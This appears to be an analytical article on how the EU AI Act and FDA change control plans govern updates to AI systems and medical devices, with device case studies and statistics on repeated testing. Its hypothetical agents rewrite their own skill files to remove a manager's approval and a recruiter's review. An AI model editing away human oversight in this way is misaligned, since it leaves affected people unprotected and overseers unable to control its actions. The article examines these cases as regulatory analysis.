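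Under the Medical Device Regulation, a notified body must also approve any change to the highest-risk devices that could affect safety or performance. The AI Act's exemption does not remove that requirement, so a manufacturer may still have to wait for approval of a planned update that needs no new assessment under the Act. MDCG 2025-6, joint guidance issued in June 2025, addresses how the two laws fit together. The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the Medical Device Regulation would let a manufacturer agree on a change plan with its notified body, which would bring EU device law closer to the FDA's approach.

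Providers also lack official advice on what counts as a substantial modification. *Article 96* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) obliges the European Commission to write guidelines on the subject, but it does not appear to have issued them by early December 2026. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) deal only with whether a system is high-risk, and leave the obligations of providers to later documents. The consultation on that draft ran until 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Guidelines on substantial modification would not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

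### Three hard cases

The CERRE paper shows how much the missing guidelines would have to settle. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, wrote it as part of a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. He works through invented cases, three of which concern modifications.

In the hiring case, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department later uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyzes applicants' videos. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification, and the retailer would become the provider.

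Schnurr then varies the case. The retailer might use the software for all its vacancies, or retrain it regularly on the latest twelve months of applications, which could shift its accuracy for some demographic groups. It might lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Schnurr does not classify these changes, because that depends on what the first assessment covered. A vendor can choose to define the assessment broadly, which lets it make more changes later without repeating the assessment but requires more work at the start. Since a hiring vendor also checks its own assessment, it has an incentive to cover many future changes without testing them thoroughly.

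The medical case involves a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. The second suggests anaesthetic doses based partly on that estimate, and the third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The fourth allocates beds, based partly on the third system's output. The vendor of the first system recalibrates its model on newer patients, as its declared plan allows, and the model becomes more accurate for the elderly. But a "high-risk" score now refers to a different group of patients from the one on which the other vendors validated their systems. The alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed the alarm software and no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

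FDA plans have the same weakness, because a manufacturer's plan covers only its own device. The weakness is more serious for agents because their skills often call one another, so an edit that improves one skill may break another that depended on its old output.

In the agentic case, a company gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant that its provider did not release as a high-risk system. The provider then adds planning and outside tool use. While pursuing a broader task, the assistant might begin to compare job applicants, although nobody decided to use it for hiring. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider. Schnurr finds that the rule fits badly here, because nobody deliberately changed the purpose. There is also no initial assessment to compare the assistant's new behavior with.

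Schnurr recommends that the Commission give criteria and examples of what does and does not count as a substantial modification. He points to existing guidance on software changes in medical devices, which includes a flowchart, and to draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. That act, an EU law on the security of digital products, defines substantial modification in almost the same way as the AI Act. Under the draft guidance, an important factor is whether an update creates risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. The Commission has since published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

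He also wants routine updates to remain outside the rule, so that providers do not avoid improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. He suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor changes has become a substantial one. The FDA expects manufacturers to compare each release with the original device. The AI Act has no such comparison, and a periodic check would be a weaker substitute because a system that edits itself daily could change a great deal between checks.

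### Does a rewritten skill file count as learning?

The agent from the first section, which deleted the manager's approval from its refund skill, would probably not be high-risk, because Annex III does not list ordinary customer service. The Act's rules on modification would not restrict its self-edits. Those rules would apply to an agent that a company sells for shortlisting job applicants. Suppose one of that agent's skills sends borderline applicants to a recruiter for review. After recruiters agree with its suggestions for months, the agent deletes this step and rejects borderline applicants itself.

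A provider would have only a weak argument that rewriting the skill file leaves the AI system unchanged. It could call the file input data, which Article 3(33) defines as data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output, since the agent reads the file much as it reads an applicant's CV. But the skill determines how the agent treats every applicant, and if it counted only as input data, an agent could replace all its instructions and legally remain the same system. Annex IV requires the provider to document the system's general logic and main design choices, and some of this agent's logic is in the skill. Schnurr also counts agent scaffolding (the code and instructions around a model) and revised system prompts among the changes that can alter a system's risks.

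If the edit does change the system, it may still qualify as learning. Recital 128 explains learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The agent's edit fits that wording because the agent still performs the same function, shortlisting, but in a new way and without a person telling it to. The phrase doesn't mention a model's weights. Lawmakers could have limited learning to weights, since they referred to weights elsewhere when they defined training data as data used for "fitting its learnable parameters".

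The recital also supports the opposite view, since it mentions a change of software architecture as something that may require a new assessment. Skills can contain code, and an agent that rewrites that code is doing what a developer does in an ordinary software update. Still, the binding text of Article 43(4) covers changes to "the high-risk AI system and its performance", which is broad enough to include a skill file. On balance, a rewritten skill probably counts as learning if the agent still does the same job. An edit that added a new function, such as interviewing applicants, would fit the recital poorly because it would change what the agent does.

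If a recruiter had to approve every edit, the adaptation would arguably no longer be automatic, and the exemption for learning might not apply. The provider could then fall back on Article 3(23), which does not treat planned changes as substantial modifications. Both articles require the provider to have foreseen the edit, so it matters less whether the adaptation counts as automatic.

A provider cannot specify the exact text of an agent's future edits in advance, just as it cannot specify the future weights of a model that learns in use. The exemption would therefore be useless if it required the provider to specify the exact result. Schnurr reads it as covering changes that the provider anticipated and assessed, within the limits of the original risk assessment. On that reading, a provider could declare kinds of edits and their limits, for example that the agent may reword its questions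 to applicants but may not alter any step that involves a recruiter. A statement that "the agent may improve its skills" would hardly meet Annex IV's requirement for a detailed description. A later section discusses whether limits on an agent's edits can be enforced in practice.

The shortlisting agent's edit would fail this test. It removed the recruiter's review and so affected compliance by weakening the human oversight that Article 14 requires. Unless the provider had planned for the edit, it is a substantial modification, and the agent needs a new conformity assessment. Planning for it would not help much, because a system without adequate oversight still breaches Article 14.

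The provider may not know that the agent has edited a skill. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs that help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. For this agent, the log would have to record every self-edit, and someone would have to read it.

An agent's self-edits could also shift it to a different purpose, for example from shortlisting applicants to ranking staff for dismissal. A change of intended purpose counts as a substantial modification, but Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, advertising and documentation, and the agent's edits change none of these. On a literal reading, the agent could therefore take up a new high-risk use without changing its intended purpose. A regulator could probably still object that the edits affected compliance, since the provider never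 tested the agent for the new use.

It is also unclear who would have to arrange the new assessment. Article 25 places the provider's duties on a third party that makes a substantial modification, but here the agent made it. If the agent edited itself in response to an employer's recruiters, the vendor and the employer could each argue that the other is responsible. The vendor seems the better candidate, because it designed an agent that could edit itself and only it could have declared the edits in advance.

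### The EU and US rules compared

The FDA's guidance is not binding, but it describes what a plan should contain in far more detail than the AI Act, which is binding but covers planned changes in a few lines of an annex. A US manufacturer must keep every planned change within the device's intended use, whereas the EU definition of a "substantial modification" excludes any change that the provider planned, apparently even one that affects the system's purpose. The provider would still have to assess the system for the new purpose at the start.

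| | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the planned changes are acceptable? | The provider itself for most listed uses, such as hiring; a notified body for medical devices and some biometric systems | The FDA, when it reviews the marketing submission |
| How specific must the plan be? | A "detailed description" of the changes and of the technical solutions that keep the system compliant, in no set format | A short list of specific changes, each with its own methods for data, retraining, testing and release |
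| What testing is required? | Signed test reports that extend to the planned changes, with metrics the provider chooses; no set comparison between versions | Acceptance criteria fixed in advance; the manufacturer compares each new version with the original and the latest one before release |

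## How have the plans been used since 2020?

Only the American scheme has much of a record, because the EU's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Between 2020 and 2025 the FDA authorized plans for 170 devices, according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 preprint based on the agency's databases and public summaries. Just 55 of these devices use AI. Plans cover only 5.7% of the AI devices authorized in those years and 0.7% of the others.

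Other researchers have counted differently. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 alone, or 16.7%.

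Errors in the FDA's records explain some of the confusion. The agency's database wrongly showed no plan for nine of the 34 radiology AI devices that had one, and the preprint identified those plans through a manual check of the summaries. The database entry for an ultrasound program called Cardiac Guidance still lists "No" under authorized plans, although the agency reviewed and cleared one, according to the clearance letter. Counts that rely on the database will tend to be too low. The FDA also wrongly told two manufacturers that it had cleared plans, and later sent corrected letters. Dabek and colleagues date the earliest plan in their sample to the third quarter of 2023, more than three years after the FDA announced its first. The true share of AI devices with plans is probably above 6%, but it is hard to say by how much.

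Use is growing, at least in radiology, where 22 of the 34 AI devices with plans received clearance in 2025, the year after the FDA finalized its guidance. Dabek and colleagues call the low overall figure a possible "missed opportunity" and suspect there are barriers that nobody has identified. Some manufacturers may have had no use for a plan. Of 870 radiology AI devices authorized since 2015, 740 had been through the FDA only once, so their makers had never filed for a significant change to the same product. Those makers may also have avoided changes because they did not want to file.

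### The first plan and its successors

The first device known to have a plan was Caption Guidance, now called Cardiac Guidance, which the FDA authorized in February 2020. The software helps medical professionals take ultrasound images of the heart. It rates the image as the user moves the probe, suggests how to move the probe, and records a clip when the quality is good enough. The public summaries of the 2020 authorization and of the first revised plan did not describe what the manufacturer, Caption Health, could change.

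The FDA (2025) cleared a second revision in January 2025 and published the company's summary, which gives a fuller account of the plan. Caption Health may retrain the algorithms, add further views of the heart, adjust settings such as thresholds and refresh rates, offer new kinds of guidance (on the patient's breathing, for example), and support other screen sizes, including mobile devices. The revision also added two tests. One checks that a modified version works as well as the original for non-expert users, and the other checks that a new interface does not interfere with critical tasks.

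The company's second product has a more detailed public plan. Caption Interpretation estimates the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. The FDA had already cleared the software, and Caption Health returned in September 2022 only to add a plan. The agency responded by creating a new device type whose definition includes having a plan. The classification took effect on February 24, 2023, according to the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026). Makers of such devices must state on the label that a plan exists and include a version history.

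FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* lists four permitted changes: training on more data, adding ultrasound views, optimizing how the software runs the algorithms, and making the algorithms faster. The plan requires a minimum share of new cases in each test set and limits how often the company may reuse a set for the same purpose, but the document gives neither number.

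Under one of the published acceptance criteria, the software's estimates must fall within 9.2 percentage points of the experts' estimates, measured as a root-mean-square deviation, a kind of average error that gives extra weight to large mistakes. The version the FDA cleared had a deviation of 7.21 points. A later version could therefore be noticeably less accurate than the cleared one and still meet this criterion. The published list is incomplete, so the full plan may also require a comparison with earlier versions.

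### A plan with no retraining

PathAI's AISight Dx lets pathologists view and manage digital images of tissue slides and make diagnoses from them. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the device's plan allows PathAI to add web browsers, as well as scanners, image file formats and displays that the FDA has already cleared. The plan includes no retraining.

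PathAI picks each candidate scanner or file format and runs the tests. For a new scanner, it must conduct a clinical study and check measurements and loading times. For an additional file format from a cleared scanner, it can compare images pixel by pixel. The images count as identical if the color difference is below 3 units on a standard scale for 95% of pixels. If a format fails this test, PathAI may try a clinical study instead. Such a plan is easy to write because few changes are possible and the company can describe a correct result exactly.

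The FDA cleared PathAI's AISight Dx on June 26, 2025, according to *K243391*, an unofficial copy of the agency's record. By September 2, PathAI had used its change control plan to add two Roche scanners, the laboratory trade magazine MLO reported in *PathAI expands AISight Dx primary diagnosis clearance* (2025).

### New models for radiation therapy

Contour ProtégéAI+, made by GE HealthCare's MIM Software, outlines organs on CT and MR scans, and clinicians use the outlines to plan radiation treatment. On March 27, 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared a new version with a change control plan. Under the plan, MIM may add models for more parts of the body, retrain existing models on better data or on network designs that the FDA has already cleared, and build or adapt models for a particular type of scan taken on radiation therapy machines.

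MIM's summary gives unusually specific criteria. A new outline's Dice score, which measures how far two outlines overlap from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match), must be above 0.5 for a small structure, 0.65 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one, with a statistical margin. The average distance between the software's boundary and the reference boundary must be below 3 millimeters. Users also try the model as a third test. A retrained model must also pass a non-inferiority comparison with the most recently released version on both numerical tests.

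A structure needs to pass only two of the three tests. MIM could therefore release a retrained model whose outline of the bladder overlapped less with the reference than its predecessor's did, if the boundary distance and the users' ratings were satisfactory. Each model as a whole must also pass a test of how much correction its outlines need, and MIM checks subgroups defined by age, sex, scanner and other factors.

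MIM decides when to retrain and when to release. It then notifies customers of each update by email or direct contact and sends them release notes so they can decide whether to install it.

### Has any device updated itself in use?

The plans do not appear to have been used for devices that keep learning after release. According to Caption Health's summary, its algorithms are "locked" before release and "do not continuously learn in the field". The company deploys a single version across the United States and asks every customer to upgrade. MIM lets customers decide whether to install updates, and PathAI's plan covers no learning. Afdideh and colleagues describe AI devices on sale as generally locked and add that even changes within an authorized plan require controlled validation.

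The FDA has also written this limit into some of its product categories. Its definition for a common type of radiology software that processes and analyzes images covers "nonadaptive" machine learning and excludes adaptive algorithms. The preprint reports a real-time update mechanism in one of the 34 radiology AI devices with plans, the mammography program MammoScreen BD, but the mechanism it describes is a set of alerts for deviations after a modification, which is a form of monitoring.

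A plan that allows automatic updates could have been authorized, because some public summaries do not list the planned changes. But the FDA has offered since 2024 to consider such plans, and no manufacturer appears to have publicly taken up the offer. The record since 2020 is therefore evidence about companies that retrain, test and release new versions themselves. It is weak evidence of how a plan would work for a system that changes without anyone deciding to release the change.

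### What one update achieved

Outsiders rarely see the results of a planned update, but IMVARIA has published some for its software, Fibresolve. Fibresolve analyzes chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorized the first version in 2024 together with a plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, describe the second version in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (2026).

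The company combined the original model with a second neural network that also considers a patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. If this information is missing, the software uses the original model. This substantial redesign shows that a plan can permit more than retraining the same network on new data.

The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients from the first version's main study. Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 patients who had the disease, compared with 34 for version 1. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly cleared, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Neither gain was statistically significant, but version 2 passed because the plan required only that it be non-inferior to version 1, with a margin of ten percentage points, and that it meet the original targets of more than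 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

Ten points is a wide margin for a test that detects about four in ten cases. A loss of that size would have meant missing about eight of the 34 patients version 1 found. The researchers say the margin came from the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance, so a small original study led to a lenient test for version 2. Running both versions on the same patients made the comparison more precise, and the company trained the new network on scans from people outside that group. Still, if IMVARIA tests versions 3 and 4 on the same 300 patients, it could gradually adapt its software to them.

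### Did plans save time, and did anything go wrong?

Nobody appears to have compared matched products with and without plans, so the evidence on speed comes from individual cases and the companies' own statements. The FDA took 238 days to clear AISight Dx and 179 days to clear the new Contour ProtégéAI+, according to *Contour ProtégéAI+*, another unofficial copy of FDA data. PathAI added the Roche scanners within ten weeks of AISight Dx's clearance, much sooner than a second review of similar length would have allowed. This comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, because a review of two extra scanners might have been shorter than the review of a whole product, and PathAI may have begun testing the scanners before clearance.

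PathAI's view, according to the headline of Barrow's (2025) interview, *PathAI Talks PCCPs*, is that the plan "Saves Time And Money". GE HealthCare (2026) said in its June 2026 announcement that the plan for Contour ProtégéAI+ "allows us to iterate more quickly", but this was an expectation about future updates.

There is no well-known case of a planned update that harmed patients or led to a recall. That is weak reassurance, since few devices have plans and the FDA's database of adverse events misses gradual losses of accuracy. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarizes a study of 950 AI devices authorized through November 2024. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. The summary gives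 no information on whether any recall followed a software update.

### Thin disclosure and the cost of a plan

Critics complain most that the public can learn little about the plans. Dabek and colleagues found that 90% of the public summaries listed the planned changes, 83% mentioned a protocol for making them, and 72% covered all four elements the researchers looked for, which included an impact assessment and how the manufacturer would notify users. The preprint looked for more detail. It scored the 34 radiology summaries from 0 to 8 for completeness, and the average was 5. It rated 26 summaries as describing the plan specifically, five as describing it only in general terms and three as not describing it at all. No summary disclosed how much drift in the data would trigger retraining. The preprint recommends that the FDA make standardized reporting a condition of authorization.

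These scores measure only the published summaries. The researchers counted anything unpublished as absent, so a good plan can score poorly. Disclosure has improved. Caption Health's 2020 summaries did not describe its plan, and six years later MIM published numerical thresholds for every size of structure. But a hospital deciding whether to install an update needs the test results as well as the thresholds. MIM promises to put the results in its user guides, and the FDA's rules for devices like Caption Interpretation require the label to include a summary of current performance.

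The other main complaint is that a plan takes work before anyone knows whether it will be useful. Published figures on the cost are lacking. Dabek and colleagues found that companies with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, which suggests that plans are not only for large firms, although the finding does not cover companies that gave up. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on the EU's plans, adds that a manufacturer can include only the changes it can already foresee, and that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot foresee them. Caption Health has partly overcome this limit by expanding its plan twice, but each expansion needed FDA clearance, and the second took 110 days. A manufacturer whose ideas change every few months would gain little from a plan that takes almost four months to revise.

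### Japan and other countries

Japan put a similar scheme into law before the United States did. Under a 2019 amendment to its law on drugs and medical devices, in force since September 2020, a manufacturer can ask the regulator to confirm a plan for future changes, then give notice of each change instead of applying for a new approval. The scheme is called IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice). Companies outside the United States also use the American route. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans for 2024, of which 11 belonged to foreign developers, including three in Israel and two in France.

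## How can repeated updates be tested without the errors adding up?

A manufacturer with an authorized plan may release a dozen versions of its device before a regulator looks at it again. The device can get worse even if each version passes a sound test. Small permitted losses can accumulate, a bad version can pass by luck if the manufacturer runs enough tests, and developers who reuse a test set can fit their models to it. Since the FDA's 2019 discussion paper, statisticians have developed remedies for all three problems, but these either require more test cases or block some good updates.

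### Non-inferiority testing

Many planned updates don't have to beat the version they replace on every measure. For a device such as the intensive care monitor, the manufacturer may need to show only that sensitivity has not fallen by more than the non-inferiority margin, and must presume a larger fall until the data show otherwise. According to *Through the looking glass*, a guide to these tests in clinical trials, the new version passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity (new minus old) lies above the negative margin. With the usual 95% interval, a version that has lost exactly the margin passes about 2.5% of the time.

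A company could instead release every update unless the data showed significant harm. Under this looser rule, harmful updates are more likely to pass when tests are small and noisy, because the harm is harder to detect. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, work through a case in which an update loses 20 points, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. The company would release this update 56% of the time under the looser rule, and less than 0.1% of the time under a non-inferiority test.

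They also simulated an update that slightly exceeded the tolerated loss in one of 32 subgroups, with 512 cases in each. The update was released in 99.7% of trials under the looser rule, compared with 2.6% under a non-inferiority test. Running a non-inferiority test in every subgroup needs no correction for the number of subgroups, because the update must pass all of them. But this requirement also makes good updates more likely to fail. An update with an 80% chance of passing in each of five independent subgroups has only a 33% chance of passing in all five.

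Developers often use an even simpler rule and accept any update that scores higher on validation data. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested this rule on 12 retrospective clinical tasks by scoring each accepted update again on data set aside from the start. One in five accepted updates was a false improvement, meaning it was no better than the old model, or worse. False improvements were most common among the smallest gains. Across five collections of tasks, they made up 38% to 64% of the accepted updates that gained half a point or less. Sunaryono proposes choosing an update on one part of the data, judging it on another, and accepting it only if the lower confidence bound on its gain exceeds a minimum. This rule accepted no false improvements on the clinical tasks.

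### How many cases one comparison takes

Suppose that the old and new versions have the same true sensitivity, p, and that the manufacturer tests each on a separate sample of patients who have the disease. The number of patients it needs for each version is approximately

n = 2p(1 − p)(z_α + z_β)² / δ²

where δ is the margin. The value of z_α depends on the error rate, meaning the chance of passing a version that has lost the full margin, and is 1.96 for a one-sided rate of 2.5%. The value of z_β depends on the power, the chance that an equally good version will pass, and is 0.84 for a power of 80%. *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives a more general formula in which the two rates can differ.

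For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five points, 2p(1 − p) is 0.18 and (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85. Their product divided by 0.05² gives about 565 diseased cases per version. If one patient in 20 has the disease, the manufacturer must collect data on about 11,300 patients. One in five equally good updates will still fail by chance. For the same rates and margin but a looser error rate of 5%, the sample-size program *artbin* gives 457 cases per group. The formula gives about 445 at that error rate, and the small difference comes from the statistical test the program assumes.

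The margin has the largest effect on the number of cases needed because the formula squares it. A two-point margin requires about 3,530 cases per version, and a one-point margin about 14,100. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to prefer wide margins, and *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* raises the same concern about drug trials. A version that is truly better needs fewer cases. If the new version's sensitivity is 92%, about 260 cases per version are enough for a five-point margin.

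A manufacturer needs even fewer patients if it runs both versions on the same ones. The term 2p(1 − p) is the rate at which two versions with unrelated errors would disagree about whether a patient has the disease, which is 18% in this example. A retrained model usually resembles its predecessor, so the two disagree less often. If they disagree on only 8% of diseased cases, the manufacturer needs about 250 patients in total. This helps explain how IMVARIA could test Fibresolve on 83 patients with the disease, when the formula gives about 380 per version at its margin.

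When the old and new versions of a model give the same answer on a case, they get the same score whatever the correct answer is, so a specialist doesn't need to label it. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this fact to choose which cases to label, and tests the procedure on 785 pairs of old and new models that classified text, documents or images. With a tolerated loss of one point, 56% of the audits of harmless updates needed no labels, because the two versions disagreed too rarely for the loss to exceed that limit. For harmless updates that changed more answers, the median audit took 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when cases were labeled regardless of disagreement. The method works only if the score depends on the model's final answer and not, for example, on its confidence.

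*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) applies a similar idea to trials that measure patient outcomes after doctors use a model. If the old and updated models make the same decision about a type of patient, investigators can reuse results from the old model's trial. The more often the models agree, the fewer new patients the investigators need to enroll.

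### Small losses that add up

If a manufacturer makes ten updates, and each may lose up to two percentage points of sensitivity against its predecessor, a device that started at 90% could fall to 70% without failing a test. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, describes how drug B can prove non-inferior to drug A, and drug C to drug B, while nobody checks how much of A's original benefit is left.

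Losing all 20 points is very unlikely, because a version that has lost the full margin rarely passes. Versions with smaller losses pass more often. If the manufacturer has sized its test for a two-point margin, a version that is one point worse has about a 28% chance of passing, and the next version is then tested only against that weaker one.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated repeated updates to a diagnostic classifier. An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than five points and at least one of them improved. The simulated manufacturer proposed a new version at each of 200 time points. Each version gained 1.25 points on one measure and lost 2.5 on the other, and the measures swapped roles with each update. Each update was acceptable on its own, but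 two in a row left both measures 1.25 points lower.

When the manufacturer compared each proposed update only with the latest approved version, it released about nine updates on average. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%, and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. When it compared each proposed update with the original device instead, both measures stayed within about one percentage point of their starting values.

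Comparing each update only with the original device protects only the original level of performance. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds, then alternately worsened and improved for ten rounds at a time. A manufacturer that checked only against the original released about 42 updates and finished at about 75% on both measures, losing much of its earlier improvement. Feng, Emerson and Simon therefore recommend comparing a new version with every version approved so far, from oldest to newest, and stopping at the first failure. With this approach, the device finished at about 80%. The manufacturer can run each comparison at the full error rate, because a bad version is approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail. However, the manufacturer must keep every old version in working order.

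The FDA expects a comparison with the original and with the latest version, which lies between these approaches. A device that has improved a great deal could still slide back in small steps until it was one margin below its original level. (The FDA's predicate rule fixes the point of comparison between companies in the same way, at the version the agency cleared.)

### Too many chances to pass

Even with the right comparison, each test can pass an unacceptable update. If a manufacturer tests 20 unacceptable updates, each on new patients and each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Updates much worse than the margin would pass less often. A company that retrains its model every month would reach 20 tests in less than two years. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a company tested 100 candidate updates on one data set, all of them just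 beyond the tolerated loss, and could release any that passed. It released a harmful update in 97.5% of trials. When they divided the permitted error rate among the candidates, the figure fell to 3.0%.

Statisticians call the total permitted error an error budget. If a manufacturer knows that it will test 20 updates, it can give each one a twentieth of the budget, or 0.25% if the budget is 5%. If it doesn't know the number, it can give each update a smaller share than the one before. Balachandran makes the share proportional to 1/r² for update number r, so that the total stays finite however many updates there are. The first update gets 61% of the budget, the tenth 0.6% and the hundredth 0.006%.

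The number of diseased cases needed per update grows slowly. With a total error budget of 2.5%, the same 90% sensitivity, the five-point margin and 80% power, the sample-size formula gives about 650 cases for the first update, 1,430 for the tenth and 2,190 for the hundredth. But if the manufacturer uses new patients every time, it needs about 11,600 cases to test its first ten updates, compared with 5,650 without the correction. If it applies the correction but keeps each test at 565 cases, the tenth update has only a 21% chance of passing even if it is exactly as good as the original.

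Feng, Emerson and Simon control errors only within a moving window, so each new test's share of the error budget doesn't keep shrinking. In their simulations, the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 rounds was capped at 0.2, and a test's share of the budget became available again when the test left the window. In a variant, the manufacturer could also regain some of the budget by proving that a version was better than its predecessors.

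They measured the drawback in a simulation where every proposed update improved both measures by four points. With the windowed budget and comparisons with all earlier versions, the manufacturer released about three updates and averaged 75.3% sensitivity over the whole period. A manufacturer that released everything averaged 79.0%. Both finished at about 80%, so patients lost some of the benefit only temporarily. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on the device. A few months' delay would probably matter less for an organ-outlining program, whose work clinicians correct anyway, than for a model that detects strokes.

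### When developers learn the test set

A manufacturer can hardly collect hundreds of new diseased cases for every minor update, so it will want to reuse the same test set. Its developers then learn about those particular patients from each result. They may keep a change because it helped on the test set, even though it does nothing for other patients, and after enough rounds the score reflects how well the device fits the test set more than how well it works on other patients.

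Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, showed how quickly errors can add up when test data is reused. Four of the six authors worked at the FDA. Their simulated developer began with the best possible model, so every change would make it worse. The developer then tried 50 changes on a test set of 100 cases by adjusting the weight of variables unrelated to the outcome. Whenever a change passed, the developer went further in the same direction.

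When each test had a 10% error rate with no correction for repeated testing, the developer got at least one inferior model approved in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02 on the test set, but its true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

Computer scientists had already studied the problem outside medicine. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a "reusable holdout", a test set that analysts can consult only through an algorithm. If a model's scores on the training data and the holdout are close, the algorithm only confirms that they are. If the scores differ, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. Because each answer reveals so little about the holdout, analysts can check a very large number of models, provided that few of them are overfitted. But Feng, Pennello and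 colleagues point out that methods with such guarantees need test sets far larger than many medical developers can assemble.

One approach is to tell the developer only whether each update passed, which makes it possible to count every update the developer could make in response. After one result there are two possible next updates, one after a pass and one after a failure. After two results there are four, and over 15 tests there are 32,767 in total. Dividing the error budget among all of them makes each test extremely strict, but the overall error guarantee then holds even if the developer deliberately tries to fit the test set.

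Feng, Pennello and colleagues found three ways to relax the correction for repeated testing while still limiting the overall error rate. When an update passes, the manufacturer can transfer that update's share of the error budget to later tests. It can also account for how similar the updates are, since 15 near-copies of a model don't have 15 independent chances of passing by luck. Finally, it can write down an exact procedure for producing updates before it starts. The closer its real updates are to the ones this procedure would have produced, the smaller the correction.

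They compared these methods in a case where a developer kept retraining its model on new patients and tested up to 15 updates on a set of 800 cases. Each time an update passed, the next one had to show a larger gain over the original model.

| Method | Average number of updates approved |
|---|---|
| Budget divided equally among all possible updates | 2 |
| Budget transferred after each approval | 4.5 |
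| Transfer, with allowance for similar updates | 5 |
| Transfer, with a procedure written in advance | 5.5 |

The developer's final AUC was 0.75 with the strictest method and 0.80 with a procedure written in advance. The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive care records, where the model predicted dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead, but the differences were smaller.

The last method suits change plans well, because a manufacturer must already describe its retraining in the Modification Protocol, but the limit on feedback is harder to fit into them. If a version fails, the manufacturer may want to find out why, and the FDA expects a root cause analysis before the manufacturer tests again. Examining the failed cases one by one reveals much more than whether the version passed. After that, the manufacturer should probably retire the test set, or at least keep the people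 who studied the failures from working on the next model.

### New cases for every update

If the manufacturer tests each update on new patients, what developers learned from earlier test results cannot bias the next test. The manufacturer can therefore examine the results in as much detail as it likes, though it still needs an error budget. New cases are hard to get for most clinical models, except when a computer can generate the test data.

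*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies two agents that analyze data and change between analyses. One judged whether two drug products deliver the same amount of the active substance to the body, and the other judged whether a new feature on a shopping app increased purchases. An agent made an error if it reported an effect or equivalence that did not exist, and its error rate was supposed to stay at or below 5%. For each proposed version, Sun and colleagues froze the agent, simulated new studies in which the correct answer was "no", and counted how often the agent got it wrong. They released the version only if an upper bound on its error rate was low enough in every scenario, and they divided the risk of a wrong release over all future updates using the 1/r² rule.

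A language model proposed one update in each of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated the process 20 times. With no checks, the error rate reached 9.8% for the drug agent and 18.3% for the shopping agent. A fixed set of stored test cases worked for the shopping agent, but for the drug agent it let through a version with an error rate above 5% in a fifth of the runs. With new simulated data each time, the rates never exceeded 4.5% and 4.4% in the scenarios tested, but the agents lost some power to detect real effects. They kept 82% and 96% of the power they would have had if the researchers had known each version's true performance and picked the best valid updates.

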